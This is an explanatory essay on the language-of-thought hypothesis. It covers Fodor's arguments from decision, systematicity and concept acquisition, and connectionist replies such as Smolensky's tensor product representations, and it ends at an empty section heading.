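# The language of thought and whether syntax can cause behaviour

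## What the language-of-thought hypothesis says

The language-of-thought hypothesis is the theory that people think in an inner system of symbols that resembles a language. Its words combine into sentences, and the meaning of a sentence depends on its words and their arrangement. The usual name for this inner language is Mentalese. Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher, gave the theory its modern form in *The Language of Thought* (1975). Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about whether Mentalese exists and what it would explain if it did.

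The theory is meant to explain ordinary behaviour. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Mary walks to the refrigerator because she wants orange juice and believes there is some inside. Nearly everyone would accept that explanation, and it seems to be causal. But Mary's legs move because her muscles contract, and her muscles contract because nerves fire. If her belief helped cause the walk, it is natural to look for something in her nervous system that was the belief, and then to ask which of its properties affected the nerves and muscles that moved her legs.

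### The terms

Mary believes that there is juice in the refrigerator. Her belief is a propositional attitude, and so is wanting, fearing or intending that something be the case. Bertrand Russell, who introduced the term, took such a state to be a relation between a person and a proposition, an abstract item that is true or false. Fodor added a physical mental representation between the two, an inner state or event that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate. Mary's representation means that there is juice in the refrigerator, and if somebody finished the carton last night, she still has the representation but it is false. Aydede, in *Language of Thought Hypothesis*, explains that this extra step is attractive because it is puzzling how an abstract proposition could affect what a body does, whereas a physical symbol that has the proposition as its meaning is at least the right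 sort of thing to have effects.

A representation, like a word, can occur more than once. On a shopping list that reads "apple juice, orange juice", the word "juice" is one type with two tokens. If Mary had the same thought about the refrigerator yesterday, the two occurrences are tokens of one Mentalese sentence. Most writers on the subject assume that the tokens are neural states or events. Only a token exists at a time and a place, so only a token could have made Mary walk, though its type may matter to what it does.

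Syntax is the form of a symbol or sentence and the arrangement of its parts, and semantics is what the symbol or sentence stands for. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (Porot and Mandelbaum, 2025) illustrates the difference with "Louise called Abdel" and "Abdel called Louise". Somebody who knows no English can see the syntactic difference between them, which is that the same three words are in a different order. Who phoned whom is part of their semantics.

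The example also illustrates compositionality: the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and on how they combine. Only some strings of words in a sentence count as parts in this sense. In "the candidate from Trenton has a toupee", another of Porot and Mandelbaum's examples, "has a toupee" is a constituent but "Trenton has" is not, even though the words are adjacent. Pictures don't divide into parts in the same way. The word "red" can be removed from "a red dog", but a painting of a red dog has no separate piece for the redness, because the same patch of paint gives both the colour and the shape.

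Finally, a sentence is in Mary's "belief box" if it plays the causal role of something she believes: perception tends to put it there, she reasons from it, and together with her desires it leads to action. The phrase is a placeholder for a role that psychology has yet to describe exactly, not a claim that the brain contains a box. "Desire box" and "intention box" work the same way. The same sentence can have different effects in different boxes. The sentence about juice in the refrigerator would be more likely to send Mary to the shop if it were in her desire box than if it were in her belief box.

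### Computing with symbols

The modern form of the hypothesis models thinking on the Turing machine, an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. A processor moves along a tape of squares, each of which holds one symbol or is blank. A fixed table of rules determines what the processor writes, which way it moves and what state it enters next, based on its current state and what it finds on the square. Suppose the tape holds two strokes, a plus sign and three more strokes. The processor moves right until it reaches the plus sign, replaces it with a stroke, continues to the first blank square, then steps back one square and erases the stroke there. Five strokes remain, so the machine has added two and three, though no step depended on the strokes standing for numbers. The machine would have worked the same way if people used strokes to mean something else, but it would have failed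 if the plus sign had an unfamiliar shape.

Symbolic computation in Mary would work the same way, but with sentences instead of the machine's strokes. (Philosophers often write Mentalese as English words in capitals, since nobody knows what the real symbols look like.) Suppose her desire box contains I GET JUICE and her belief box contains IF I GO TO THE REFRIGERATOR THEN I GET JUICE. When the part of a believed sentence after THEN matches a sentence in the desire box, a rule might copy the part between IF and THEN into the intention box. Mary's intention box would then contain I GO TO THE REFRIGERATOR. This rule is much too crude to describe anyone's psychology, because it would also make Mary intend to rob her neighbour if she believed that robbing him would get her juice. Still, the rule works purely by matching shapes, and the result is sensible given what the shapes mean. Fodor thought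 that this combination explained how a physical thing could be rational.

### Four claims under one name

Writers have used the name "language of thought" for several claims, alone or in bundles. There are four to keep apart:

1. Propositional attitudes are relations to inner representations. Mary believes that there is juice in the refrigerator if and only if a representation with that meaning is in her belief box.
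2. Those representations have sentence-like parts.
3. Thinking is computation over those parts.
4. The computation responds only to the form of the representations, and never to their meaning.

The claim that attitudes are relations to representations needs a restriction. Mary believes, in some sense, that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but she has probably never considered the matter, and it would be odd to say that a sentence about it was in her belief box all along. Fodor therefore limited the claim to states that cause something, under the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". The claim also leaves open what the representations are like. David Armstrong, and later David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, proposed that beliefs are relations to inner maps, which have parts but are not structured like sentences. Maps do not easily account for logically complex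 beliefs, such as Mary's belief that if the juice is not in the refrigerator then somebody drank it, because the negation of a map is not a map.

The representational version of the hypothesis, as Chalmers calls it in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, adds sentence-like parts. At a minimum, a thinker has representations such as BIDEN and PRESIDENT that combine into BIDEN IS PRESIDENT and can recur in other thoughts, as BIDEN does in BIDEN IS FROM DELAWARE. Practically everyone agrees that what Mary intends can be complex, for instance that she fetch the juice and fetch the milk. Fodor held that her state of intending is complex too. On his view, the sentence in her intention box has a part that is a token of the same type she would have there if she intended only to fetch the juice.

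Nothing so far concerns how the parts get processed. On the computational version, as Chalmers defines it, thinking is computation and the words of Mentalese are its basic units, so that JUICE is a single symbol for the purposes of meaning and also for the purposes of the rules. The two could come apart. In many neural networks the representation of juice is a pattern spread over a large number of units, and the computing goes on among the units, none of which stands for anything on its own. A mind like that could have thoughts with sentence-like parts, and so fit the representational version, while the computational version was false of it. (The terminology varies. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, applies "computational" to the weaker idea that some kind of computation or other processes the inner sentences, and "classical" to the view that the processing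 is digital.)

The claim that only the form of mental symbols affects how they are processed goes beyond the claim that the mind computes, although the adding machine above makes the first seem to follow from the second. Ned Block, Christopher Peacocke and others accept that the mind computes but reject the claim about form. On their view, the meaning of a mental symbol for "and" can itself influence what happens to sentences that contain it.

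A person can therefore accept the earlier claims on the list without the later ones. Medieval defenders of mental language had to stop before computation, since no one had yet described a Turing machine. A person can even skip the start of the list, as Stephen Stich did in 1983 when he kept sentence-like structure in the head but gave up the idea that psychology should attribute meaning to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry, *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (1998), builds the form-only claim into its opening definition, so a reader who follows it will count Block as an opponent of mental language when he disputes one doctrine about how computation works. Keeping the claims separate also matters for evidence, since an experiment showing that thoughts have reusable parts supports the representational version but does little to support or undermine the claims about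 computation and form.

### Mentalese, English, and what people say about themselves

Mentalese is supposed to be distinct from natural languages such as English and Spanish. Rey (1998), in *Language of thought*, notes that it could exist in the brains of chimpanzees and of people who claim not to think in words. Not everyone who believes in a language of thought separates it from natural language in this way. Harman (1975), in *Language, thought, and communication*, defended the idea that a language like English becomes part of the system a person thinks with, against the view that hearers translate it into some other inner code.

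Several things in Mary's case may have syntax, and "syntax causes behaviour" is a different claim about each. If she hears someone say "the juice is in the fridge and the milk is in the car", the order of the words affects where she walks. If "juice" and "milk" were swapped, she would go to the car. No one disputes this claim about spoken English. The claim about Mentalese is that the arrangement of symbols in some neural state, which she cannot inspect, causes her to go to the refrigerator. Inner speech is silent talking to oneself in a natural language. Mary might silently say "juice, fridge" as she gets up, but it is an open question whether those English words helped to move her or merely accompanied whatever did. Finally, she may give a self-report, "I went because I wanted some juice". If she says this after the walk, it cannot have caused the walk. It might describe the state that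 did, or it might be a plausible guess, and saying it might affect what she does next.

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars imagines a hungry man who says aloud "Here is an edible object" and eats it. Sellars also invents a prehistoric genius named Jones, who theorises that, given the hunger, the true cause of the eating is an inner episode modelled on the spoken sentence, and that the spoken sentence is only the end point of that episode. Jones calls such episodes "inner speech", but Sellars warns against confusing them with imagined words, so they are closer to Mentalese than to inner speech in the ordinary sense. Jones then trains his neighbours to describe their own thoughts. He applauds when a man says "I am thinking that p" and the man's behaviour fits, and frowns when it doesn't, until the man can report his thoughts fairly reliably without observing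 his own behaviour. Such reports could always be accurate and still play no part in causing the man to eat.

### From Ockham to Fodor

The idea is much older than the computer. Augustine wrote of inner words that belong to no language, and William of Ockham developed the idea into a system in *Summa Totius Logicae*, written around 1323. Ockham held that whoever utters a spoken sentence first forms a mental one that belongs to no spoken language, and that people often form mental sentences they cannot express because their language lacks the means. In *Mental Language and Mental Representation in Late Scholastic Logic*, Meier-Oeser (2004) reports that logic textbooks kept discussing mental sentences through the seventeenth century, although the theory is usually said to have dropped out of sight after the Middle Ages. He also reports that most textbook writers came to deny that such sentences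 had parts, following Gregory of Rimini, a contemporary of Ockham's. Rimini observed that "every white thing is a being" is true and "every being is white" is false, though the two have the same components. In speech, word order distinguishes them, but he thought that an indivisible mind had no room for order, so a mental sentence had to be a single simple act. Sellars and then Harman revived the compositional idea in the twentieth century, and Harman was apparently the first to use the phrase "language of thought" in its present sense, in the late 1960s. Even specialists are unsure how much of the modern theory Harman accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who did without Turing-style computation, while Piccinini quotes his 1973 description of a person as an automaton with a program and concludes that he believed in digital computing. In his 1975 book, Fodor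 explicitly combined mental sentences with computation and argued that the best psychology of the day already relied on both.

### The positions

Fodor accepted all four claims, so he held that Mary walks because sentences in her belief and desire boxes interact by virtue of their form. Chalmers and Piccinini keep thoughts with sentence-like structure but deny that mental words are the units on which the brain computes. Their dispute with Fodor is about processing, and evidence about how brains and networks work bears on it directly. Daniel Dennett's disagreement is more basic. He denies that Mary needs an inner sentence about juice to believe that there is some, because he thinks belief is a matter of the pattern in what she does. Followers of the Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky think that much of human thought relies on the language a person learned as a child, and they disagree with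 Fodor about whether a second language is needed underneath it.

Two further questions arise whichever side is right in these disagreements. The first is whether a syntactic property, such as having the form IF P THEN Q, can be a cause when neurons seem to do all the causing. If it can, the second is whether the meaning of Mary's belief also has any effect, or whether she would still have walked to the refrigerator if those shapes in her head had meant something else.

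## The case that inner sentences drive action

### What a decision requires

Mary wants something to drink, and it is raining. She could open the refrigerator, which probably has juice, or get wet walking to the shop, which certainly does. According to Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975), psychologists of the time explained such a choice roughly as follows. Mary represents her situation and the actions open to her. She works out what would probably happen if she took each action. She ranks those outcomes by preference and picks the action that does best given both her preferences and the probabilities.

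If Mary stays in, the wet walk to the shop never happens, so the walk itself cannot have put her off. Something that exists must stand in for it. Fodor concluded that anyone who decides this way needs a medium for representing actions she may never perform and outcomes that may never occur. His slogan was "no computation without representation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry, he found that the best available models of perception and concept learning also described computations over representations. If psychologists were right that these processes involve such computations, even if they had the details wrong, then the representations were real.

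The argument is only as strong as the models it relies on, and it doesn't show that the representations form a language. The same entry observes that the emphasis in 1975 was more on there being representations at all than on their having sentence-like form. One difficulty with the idea that Mary decides using mental pictures is that a picture doesn't settle what somebody is judging. A picture of a large-bellied woman could stand for a pregnant woman or an overweight one. A picture of a blue box on a red box fits both the thought that the blue box is on top and the thought that the red box is underneath, and a person can judge one without judging the other. Mary's choice also depends on thoughts of the form "if I did this, that would happen", which pictures can express no better than maps can. Fodor allowed that people may use images in thinking, but he thought that images needed something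 like a description attached before they could play a part in judgement.

### How a physical process could be rational

Thinking requires more than a series of representations that cause one another. Some quirk of Mary's wiring might make every thought about juice cause a thought about Napoleon, but that would not be reasoning. When Mary reasons well, the thought that causes her next thought is also a good reason for it. Descartes believed that no arrangement of matter could make this happen in general, and he wrote in 1637 that the rational soul must have been created separately. Fodor believed that modern logic and Turing's work on computation together supplied the mechanism that Descartes could not imagine.

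Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn give a simple illustration in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Their machine has a tape and one rule: whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on the tape, write P. Given A&B, the machine writes A. Given (A∨B∨C)&(D∨E∨F), where ∨ means "or", it writes (A∨B∨C), because the rule applies to any expression made of two parts joined by &, however complicated the parts are.

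Now suppose that the letters stand for claims about the world and that "&" means "and". A sentence joined by "and" is true only if both sides are true, so whenever the machine starts from a true sentence, the sentence it writes is also true, whatever the letters stand for. The machine has no means of checking this.

Not every formal rule preserves truth. A machine that wrote P whenever it found P∨Q would be just as mechanical, but it would write a falsehood whenever Q was true and P wasn't. The philosopher John Haugeland summed up the general idea in the motto that if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself. That holds only if somebody or something has picked the right rules. Logicians have found many of them, but Fodor's explanation doesn't cover how a brain would come to have them. It does show that a physical thing could be rational, which Descartes had denied.

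The explanation also works better for logic than for ordinary thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that even English "and" doesn't always obey the rule, since "the flag is red, white and blue" does not imply "the flag is blue". They take this to show either that English is not the language of thought or that the relation between form and meaning is subtler in Mentalese than in logic. More seriously, most everyday reasoning is not deductive. Mary infers that there is juice today from the fact that there was some yesterday, and she could be wrong. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that formal rules could preserve plausibility in such cases much as the rules of logic preserve truth. They described this as the hope on which the approach rests, and did not claim that anyone had found the rules.

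### The refrigerator machine

The rule that sent Mary to the refrigerator can now be spelled out fully enough for somebody to build it. Let the three boxes be three places in a computer's memory. The desire box contains WANT(JUICE) and the belief box contains IF(OPEN(FRIDGE), JUICE). (WANT is strictly redundant, since being in the desire box is already what makes something a desire. Here it is just a tag for the rule to match.) The machine has one rule:

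*If the desire box contains WANT(x) and the belief box contains IF(y, x), copy y into the intention box.*

The machine finds WANT( in the desire box and reads the string between the brackets, JUICE. It then searches the belief box for an expression that begins with IF( and has JUICE after its last comma, checking for JUICE letter by letter. It finds one and copies the part between IF( and that comma, OPEN(FRIDGE), into the intention box. A circuit connects the intention box to the motors. Whenever OPEN(FRIDGE) is in the box, the circuit starts a routine that makes the machine walk to the refrigerator, grasp the handle and pull.

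The rule takes a desire for x and a belief of the form "if I do y, I get x", and produces an intention to do y. If the belief is true and the machine carries out the intention, the desire will be satisfied. The rule is still not a deduction, because "I want juice" and "if I open the fridge I get juice" do not together imply that the fridge will open.

The words in capitals are there only for the reader. Arbitrary marks can replace them, as long as each word gets its own mark and the same mark replaces it in the boxes, the rule, the circuits through which the machine's camera adds beliefs, and the circuit to the motors.

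| Place | In words | In arbitrary marks |
|---|---|---|
| Desire box | WANT(JUICE) | Z(7) |
| Belief box | IF(OPEN(FRIDGE), JUICE) | K(3(M), 7) |
| Intention box, after the rule has run | OPEN(FRIDGE) | 3(M) |

The machine now matches 7 with 7, copies 3(M), and opens the refrigerator exactly as before. Somebody who examined it without knowing its history could predict every movement from the marks and the rule, and would never need to learn that 7 had anything to do with juice. (Critics of Fodor have worried that this leaves meaning with nothing to do.)

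The marks still matter, and Fodor and Pylyshyn insist that changing the symbols in a machine of this kind will make it behave quite differently. This is compatible with the earlier claim, because a change made everywhere leaves every match in place, while a change in one spot can break a match. If only the 7 in the desire box becomes an 8, the rule has nothing to copy and the machine stands still, even if 8 is a second symbol for juice. Fodor and Pylyshyn make this point about synonyms in general. Similarly, a person can want to meet the new neighbour, know how to meet Mr Jones, and do nothing because she hasn't realised that they are the same man.

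The arrangement of the marks also affects what the machine does. Suppose the belief box contains the same marks in the opposite order, K(7, 3(M)), which would mean that if there is juice, the fridge opens. The rule requires a 7 in second place, but 3(M) is there, so the rule doesn't apply and the machine behaves differently. Fodor thinks syntax drives action in this sense.

For this to be true of Mary, the arrangement has to be something physical in her brain. Fodor and Pylyshyn state the requirement with a mapping, F, from expressions to brain states. It isn't enough for F to assign a state to each simple symbol. For complex expressions it must satisfy

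F[P&Q] = R(F[P], F[Q])

where R is some physical relation between the state for P and the state for Q. The relation also has to be the same one (or one that works the same way) at every level. In (A&B)&C, whatever physically joins A to B must also join A&B to C, or else a mechanism that responded to it in one place would miss it in the other. They add that these physical properties must be the very ones that cause the behaviour. By way of contrast, they describe a neural network with a unit labelled "A&B" that excites a unit labelled "A". The labels have the right structure, but they appear only in the diagram. Somebody could relabel the units at random and the network would run on as before, whereas the marks in the refrigerator machine are what the rule operates on.

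As it stands, the rule would still have Mary rob her neighbour for his juice. Fodor's model of decision suggests representing more of each outcome and ranking the results. Suppose Mary's preferences assign 5 to JUICE, −3 to WET and −100 to ROBBED(NEIGHBOUR), and a rule gives AND(x, y) the sum of the values of its parts. The trip to the shop leads to AND(JUICE, WET), which is worth 2. The robbery leads to AND(JUICE, ROBBED(NEIGHBOUR)), which is worth −95. If the refrigerator leads to JUICE with a probability of 0.9, and an empty refrigerator counts as zero, going there is worth 4.5. A second rule copies the action with the highest number into the intention box, and Mary goes to the refrigerator. Every step still involves only matching marks and doing arithmetic on numerals. The outcomes need parts because Mary couldn't have stored a value in advance for every combination she might have to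 consider.

The repair does not solve the hard problem of determining which consequences of an action are worth working out. Opening a refrigerator, for example, has countless consequences, such as warming the milk slightly. Choosing among them takes plausible judgement, not deduction, so the idea that formal rules could do it rests on the hope that Fodor and Pylyshyn expressed about such rules in general.

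### Productivity and systematicity

A refrigerator machine could exist even if Mary were nothing like one. To show that she is like one, Fodor argued that inner sentences would explain several otherwise puzzling facts about thinkers. These arguments are inferences to the best explanation, so the strength of each depends on how well rival explanations account for the same fact.

The oldest argument starts from productivity, the apparent fact that there is no limit to the thoughts a person could have. Somebody who can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter can also think that she gave it to John's daughter's daughter, or to John's daughter's daughter's daughter. No brain has room for an infinite list of thoughts, but a finite stock of symbols can yield infinitely many sentences if the rules for combining them can be applied again to their own results.

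The obvious reply is that nobody ever has infinitely many thoughts. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, psychologists who worked on neural networks, pointed to sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which most readers can't follow even though it has only two levels of nesting. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that other kinds of nesting are easy, as in "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which a speaker can extend by several more clauses and still be understood. They added that people do better with hard sentences when they have more time, more motivation or a pencil and paper, which suggests that they are limited by memory and attention rather than by their knowledge of the language. A Turing machine with a short tape is limited in the same way, and a longer tape would let it do more without any change to its rules. Still, Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that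 a determined opponent could refuse to idealise away from what people actually do, so they set the argument aside as moot and looked for one with a weaker premise.

Fodor and Pylyshyn appealed to systematicity: whoever can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Their argument doesn't assume that people can think infinitely many thoughts, only that the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones. They introduced the point by comparing a native speaker with somebody who has memorised a phrase book. The phrase-book learner may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, whereas a native speaker who can say one can say the other. People do learn vocabulary piecemeal, since they can learn "cat" without learning "deciduous conifer", so the argument has to explain how speakers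 master combinations of words.

If the thought that John loves Mary involves a mental sentence with the parts JOHN, LOVES and MARY, it is easy to explain why anybody who can think it can also think that Mary loves John. They already have everything they need to form MARY LOVES JOHN. They may not have what they need to think that whales are mammals, and people can in fact have one of those thoughts without the other. If each thought were a single unstructured item, it would be a coincidence that the two thoughts about John and Mary always went together.

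The explanation assumes that sentences have parts, and also that JOHN and MARY are symbols of the same kind, so that either can fill either place. The second assumption is natural, but a designer could give a machine a grammar in which JOHN only ever came first. That machine's sentences would have parts, but the machine would not be systematic. Structure therefore explains systematicity only together with a grammar that treats names alike.

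Fodor and Pylyshyn extended the claim to animals that have no language. If such animals were not systematic, we should often find one that could learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle but could never learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They called this an empirical question and said they were prepared to bet on the answer, but in 1988 they offered no experiments in support.

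Critics have disputed both whether thought is systematic and whether inner sentences explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Dennett and Kent Johnson among those who think that Fodor and Pylyshyn exaggerated how systematic thought is. David Braddon-Mitchell and John Fitzpatrick accepted that it is systematic but explained this by evolution, without appealing to structured representations. Terence Horgan and John Tienson similarly suggested that creatures have to keep track of objects and their changing properties to survive. However, an animal that could notice a wolf chasing a deer but not a deer chasing a wolf might do well, so usefulness alone would seem to predict more gaps in what animals can think than Fodor and Pylyshyn believe there are. An evolutionary explanation would also account for why an ability spread, not how a brain produces it, so it could be true along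 with the structural one. It does weaken the claim that only structure could explain systematicity, which Fodor and Pylyshyn needed to argue that neural networks must either implement inner sentences or leave systematicity unexplained.

Productivity and systematicity concern which thoughts a person can have, not how she gets from one thought to the next. They therefore support the representational version of the hypothesis, which says that thoughts have structure. They give no direct support to the claim that thinking is computation, and a medieval philosopher could have used both arguments without that idea.

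Fodor and Pylyshyn based their case for computation on a fact about inference. People who can infer that it is cold from "it is cold and wet" can also infer that the shop is shut from "the shop is shut and the bus is late". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry suggests that nobody can infer A from A&B but not C from A&B&C. If each inference had its own mechanism, we would expect some people to have one and lack the other. A single operation that detaches part of any sentence with an "and" in it would let whoever has it draw all the inferences. The refrigerator machine is systematic in this way. When WANT(DRY) and IF(OPEN(UMBRELLA), DRY) are in its boxes, the same rule puts OPEN(UMBRELLA) into the intention box with no further engineering.

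This argument supports the claim that thinking consists of mechanical operations on structured symbols, but it doesn't settle whether those operations respond only to form. Everybody agrees that the operation ignores what A and B mean, since it works for any A and B. Block and Peacocke can still say that it responds to the meaning of "and", and the evidence about families of inferences fits either view. Horgan and Tienson have also questioned the premise, arguing that people depart from deductive logic more often than they would if they followed rigid rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply with the distinction they drew for productivity, between what a person knows how to do and what interferes with doing it. But if they use it too freely, no amount of bad reasoning could count as evidence against their view.

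### How anybody could learn Mentalese

Fodor held that children learn English by forming and testing hypotheses. A child hears "cat" in the presence of cats and confirms the hypothesis that "cat" refers to cats. To frame that hypothesis she must already be able to represent cats, and on Fodor's view she does so with the Mentalese word CAT. If she learned Mentalese the same way, by testing the hypothesis that CAT refers to cats, she needed another language in which to frame that hypothesis, and so on without end.

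Fodor replied that nobody learns Mentalese, because it is innate. By "innate" he meant "not learned", and he accepted that a person may come to have the concept CARBURETTOR only after some experience of carburettors. He denied that she learns the concept by using this experience as evidence. The experience might instead cause her to have the concept, as exposure to a virus causes a cold. Many readers thought his claim absurd because it seems to mean that Stone Age babies had the concept of a carburettor, but he was not claiming that.

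His argument for this was that nobody can get a concept by testing a hypothesis. Suppose an experimenter wants somebody to learn a new concept, C, which applies to whatever is green or triangular. The learner sees examples and eventually confirms the hypothesis that the C things are the ones that are green or triangular. To consider that hypothesis, she had to be able to think of things as green or triangular, so she already had the concept. She learned only that it goes with the label "C". Fodor believed that hypothesis testing was the only serious account of how learning works, so he concluded that people do not learn concepts. He was still defending the argument in 2008, and by then he called the very idea of concept learning confused.

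The most common response has been to deny that all learning is hypothesis testing. In 2009 the developmental psychologist Susan Carey argued, drawing on her experiments with young children, that children can bootstrap their way to new concepts through induction, analogy and other techniques. Fodor and Georges Rey objected that this is circular, because a child who draws the right analogy must already be able to represent what it leads to, and so already has the concept. Carey and others have replied. The two sides disagree about whether a process can be sensible enough to count as learning if the learner does not, at some stage, represent what she is about to learn. This is partly a disagreement about the word "learning", which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, probably can't be settled easily.

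The language of thought hypothesis doesn't depend on whether Fodor or Carey is right, because the regress stops either way. If Fodor is right, people acquire Mentalese words without learning them, and if Carey is right, they learn them without first stating a hypothesis in some further language. Fodor's argument also applies to anyone who thinks people have concepts, whether or not those concepts are words in an inner language, so opponents of Mentalese must answer it too.

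### Who understands it

A similar regress threatens explanations of understanding. We might naturally say that Mary understands the English word "cat" because she mentally represents what it refers to. If she does this with the Mentalese word CAT, it seems that she must understand CAT too, perhaps by representing in yet another language what CAT refers to.

The usual reply is that she doesn't understand Mentalese in that way, because she never reads or hears it. She thinks in Mentalese without thinking about it. In the refrigerator machine, 7 matched 7, the rule copied 3(M), and nothing had to look up what the marks meant. A thinker can be said to understand Mentalese only in the sense that she uses its symbols in ways that fit their meanings. For instance, she uses the symbol for "and" as its meaning would justify.

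Simon Blackburn and other critics suspect that this reply concedes too much. If Mentalese words can have meanings without anyone interpreting them, perhaps because of how they are used or connected to the world, then English words might too, with no Mentalese underneath. Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis answered in 1997 that this would be a good objection if philosophers had postulated Mentalese only to explain how people learn and understand languages. Fodor's arguments from decision, systematicity and inference don't depend on that explanation, and if they work at all, they would work for a creature that never learned to speak.

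## Structured thoughts without symbolic computation

In the refrigerator machine, the mark 7 stands for juice and is also what the rule matches and copies. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists accept that Mary's thoughts have sentence-like parts but doubt that anything in her brain does both jobs. They think the processing that sends her to the kitchen happens among neurons that don't individually stand for anything.

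### How a neural network computes

Artificial neural networks provide the model for this view. A network consists of simple units joined by one-way connections, each with a numerical weight. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that the basic operation has stayed the same since the first networks. Each unit multiplies every signal it receives by the connection's weight, adds up the results, and becomes more or less active depending on the total.

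Suppose a unit has two incoming connections, each with a weight of 1, and switches on only if its total input exceeds 1.5. It will switch on only when both of its neighbours are on, so it computes "and". With a threshold of 0.5 it would compute "or". Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described logic gates of this kind in 1943, so nobody in the later debate doubted that a network could carry out symbolic computation if an engineer wired it suitably.

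Modern networks get their weights from training instead. A program feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with other examples. The trained network seldom looks like a set of logic gates. It typically has a distributed representation of juice, which might be the activity levels 0.3, −1.2, 0.8 and so on across thousands of units, and the same units at other levels represent milk. Large language models are networks of this type that learn by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text.

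### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn posed a dilemma for anyone who hoped to explain the mind with neural networks. If a network has states with sentence-like parts, and its processes respond to how those parts are arranged, then it is a symbol system built from units and weights. A description of the units would explain how the brain runs Mentalese, much as a wiring diagram explains how a computer runs a spreadsheet, but it would not be a different theory of thinking. If the network has no such states, an engineer could build one that can represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving John as easily as one that can represent both. If human minds are never like the first kind, a theory that allows both kinds does not explain why.

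Fodor and Pylyshyn could allow that some course of training might produce a network that handled both sentences, but they objected that the theory could explain this only as luck.

According to Griffiths and colleagues, critics have usually answered either that people are less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed or that specially designed networks are more systematic than they claimed. The best-known design comes from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who published a full account of it in 1990. He wanted the network's states to have real structure without being strings of symbols.

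### A sentence as a sum

Suppose a network represents John by the activity levels (1, 1) and Mary by (1, −1). The simplest way to represent both at once is to add the numbers, which gives (2, 0). But the sum is the same whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John.

Smolensky's solution, the tensor product representation, gives each position in the sentence its own list of numbers (a vector) and multiplies each name by its position before adding. Let the agent, who loves, be (0.6, 0.8), and let the patient, who is loved, be (0.8, −0.6). Multiplying John by agent means multiplying each of John's numbers by each of the agent's, which gives a grid. John's numbers are both 1, so each row of the grid is 1 × 0.6 and 1 × 0.8. Multiplying Mary by patient gives a second grid in the same way, and the sentence is the sum of the two grids.

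| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John as agent | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 |
| Mary as patient | 0.8, −0.6 | −0.8, 0.6 |
| John loves Mary (sum) | 1.4, 0.2 | −0.2, 1.4 |
| Mary loves John (sum) | 1.4, 0.2 | 0.2, −1.4 |

To find out who the agent is in "John loves Mary", the network multiplies the matrix by the agent vector:

1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1

−0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 1

The result is (1, 1), which is the vector for John. The same procedure with the patient vector gives (1, −1), the vector for Mary. Retrieval works because the two position vectors are at right angles (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × −0.6 = 0), so Mary's contribution cancels out when the network retrieves the agent. Each position vector also has length 1, so retrieval returns John's vector at its original length. The example leaves out the verb. Adding a third position for it would require position vectors with three numbers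 each, since retrieval is exact only when no position vector is a weighted sum of the others.

A network that can store "John loves Mary" in this way has all the vectors it needs to store "Mary loves John". But no entry in the matrix is a token of John. The 1.4 in the top left corner is the sum of 0.6 from John and 0.8 from Mary, and the whole top row is the same for both sentences.

### Whether John is in the matrix

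Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that Smolensky had not explained systematicity, because such a matrix has no real constituents. By their definition, one expression is a constituent of another only if every token of the whole comes with a token of the part. Fodor still held this view in 2008, when he described constituent structure as a kind of part–whole relation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When the refrigerator machine stores IF(OPEN(FRIDGE), JUICE), it also stores JUICE, and the rule can react to it. When the network stores its matrix, the pair (1, 1) isn't stored anywhere. Multiplying the matrix by the agent vector would produce the pair, but a token that would exist only after that multiplication can't cause anything now.

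The objection is stronger because the matrix for "John loves Mary" can also be built from other vectors. Multiplying (1.4, −0.2) by the position (1, 0), multiplying (0.2, 1.4) by the position (0, 1), and adding the results gives the same matrix. Taken by itself, the matrix no more contains the vectors for John and Mary than it contains these other two vectors.

Fodor and McLaughlin also objected that Smolensky had shown only that a network could be systematic, not why a mind has to be systematic. An engineer could indeed build a tensor-product network that never combined John with the patient position. But Mentalese also explains systematicity only if its grammar treats names alike, so this objection doesn't favour Mentalese.

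The objection about causes is harder to answer. Aydede argued in 1997 that the language-of-thought hypothesis requires brain states that correspond to sentences and processes that respect the structure of those sentences, but never required mental words to sit side by side. On his view, how the hardware meets these requirements is a separate matter. If he is right, and if Smolensky's networks do explain systematicity, then they are a new way to implement a language of thought rather than an alternative to one.

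Aydede's position also suggests an answer to the problem of the two strangers. If the rest of the network responds to the result of multiplying by the agent vector, then whether John or Mary is the agent affects what happens next, and the problem no longer arises. Fodor could not easily accept this answer, because he explains a mental word's effects by saying that a token of it is physically there for a rule to react to, and Aydede's defence gives up that claim.

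### Changing a sentence without taking it apart

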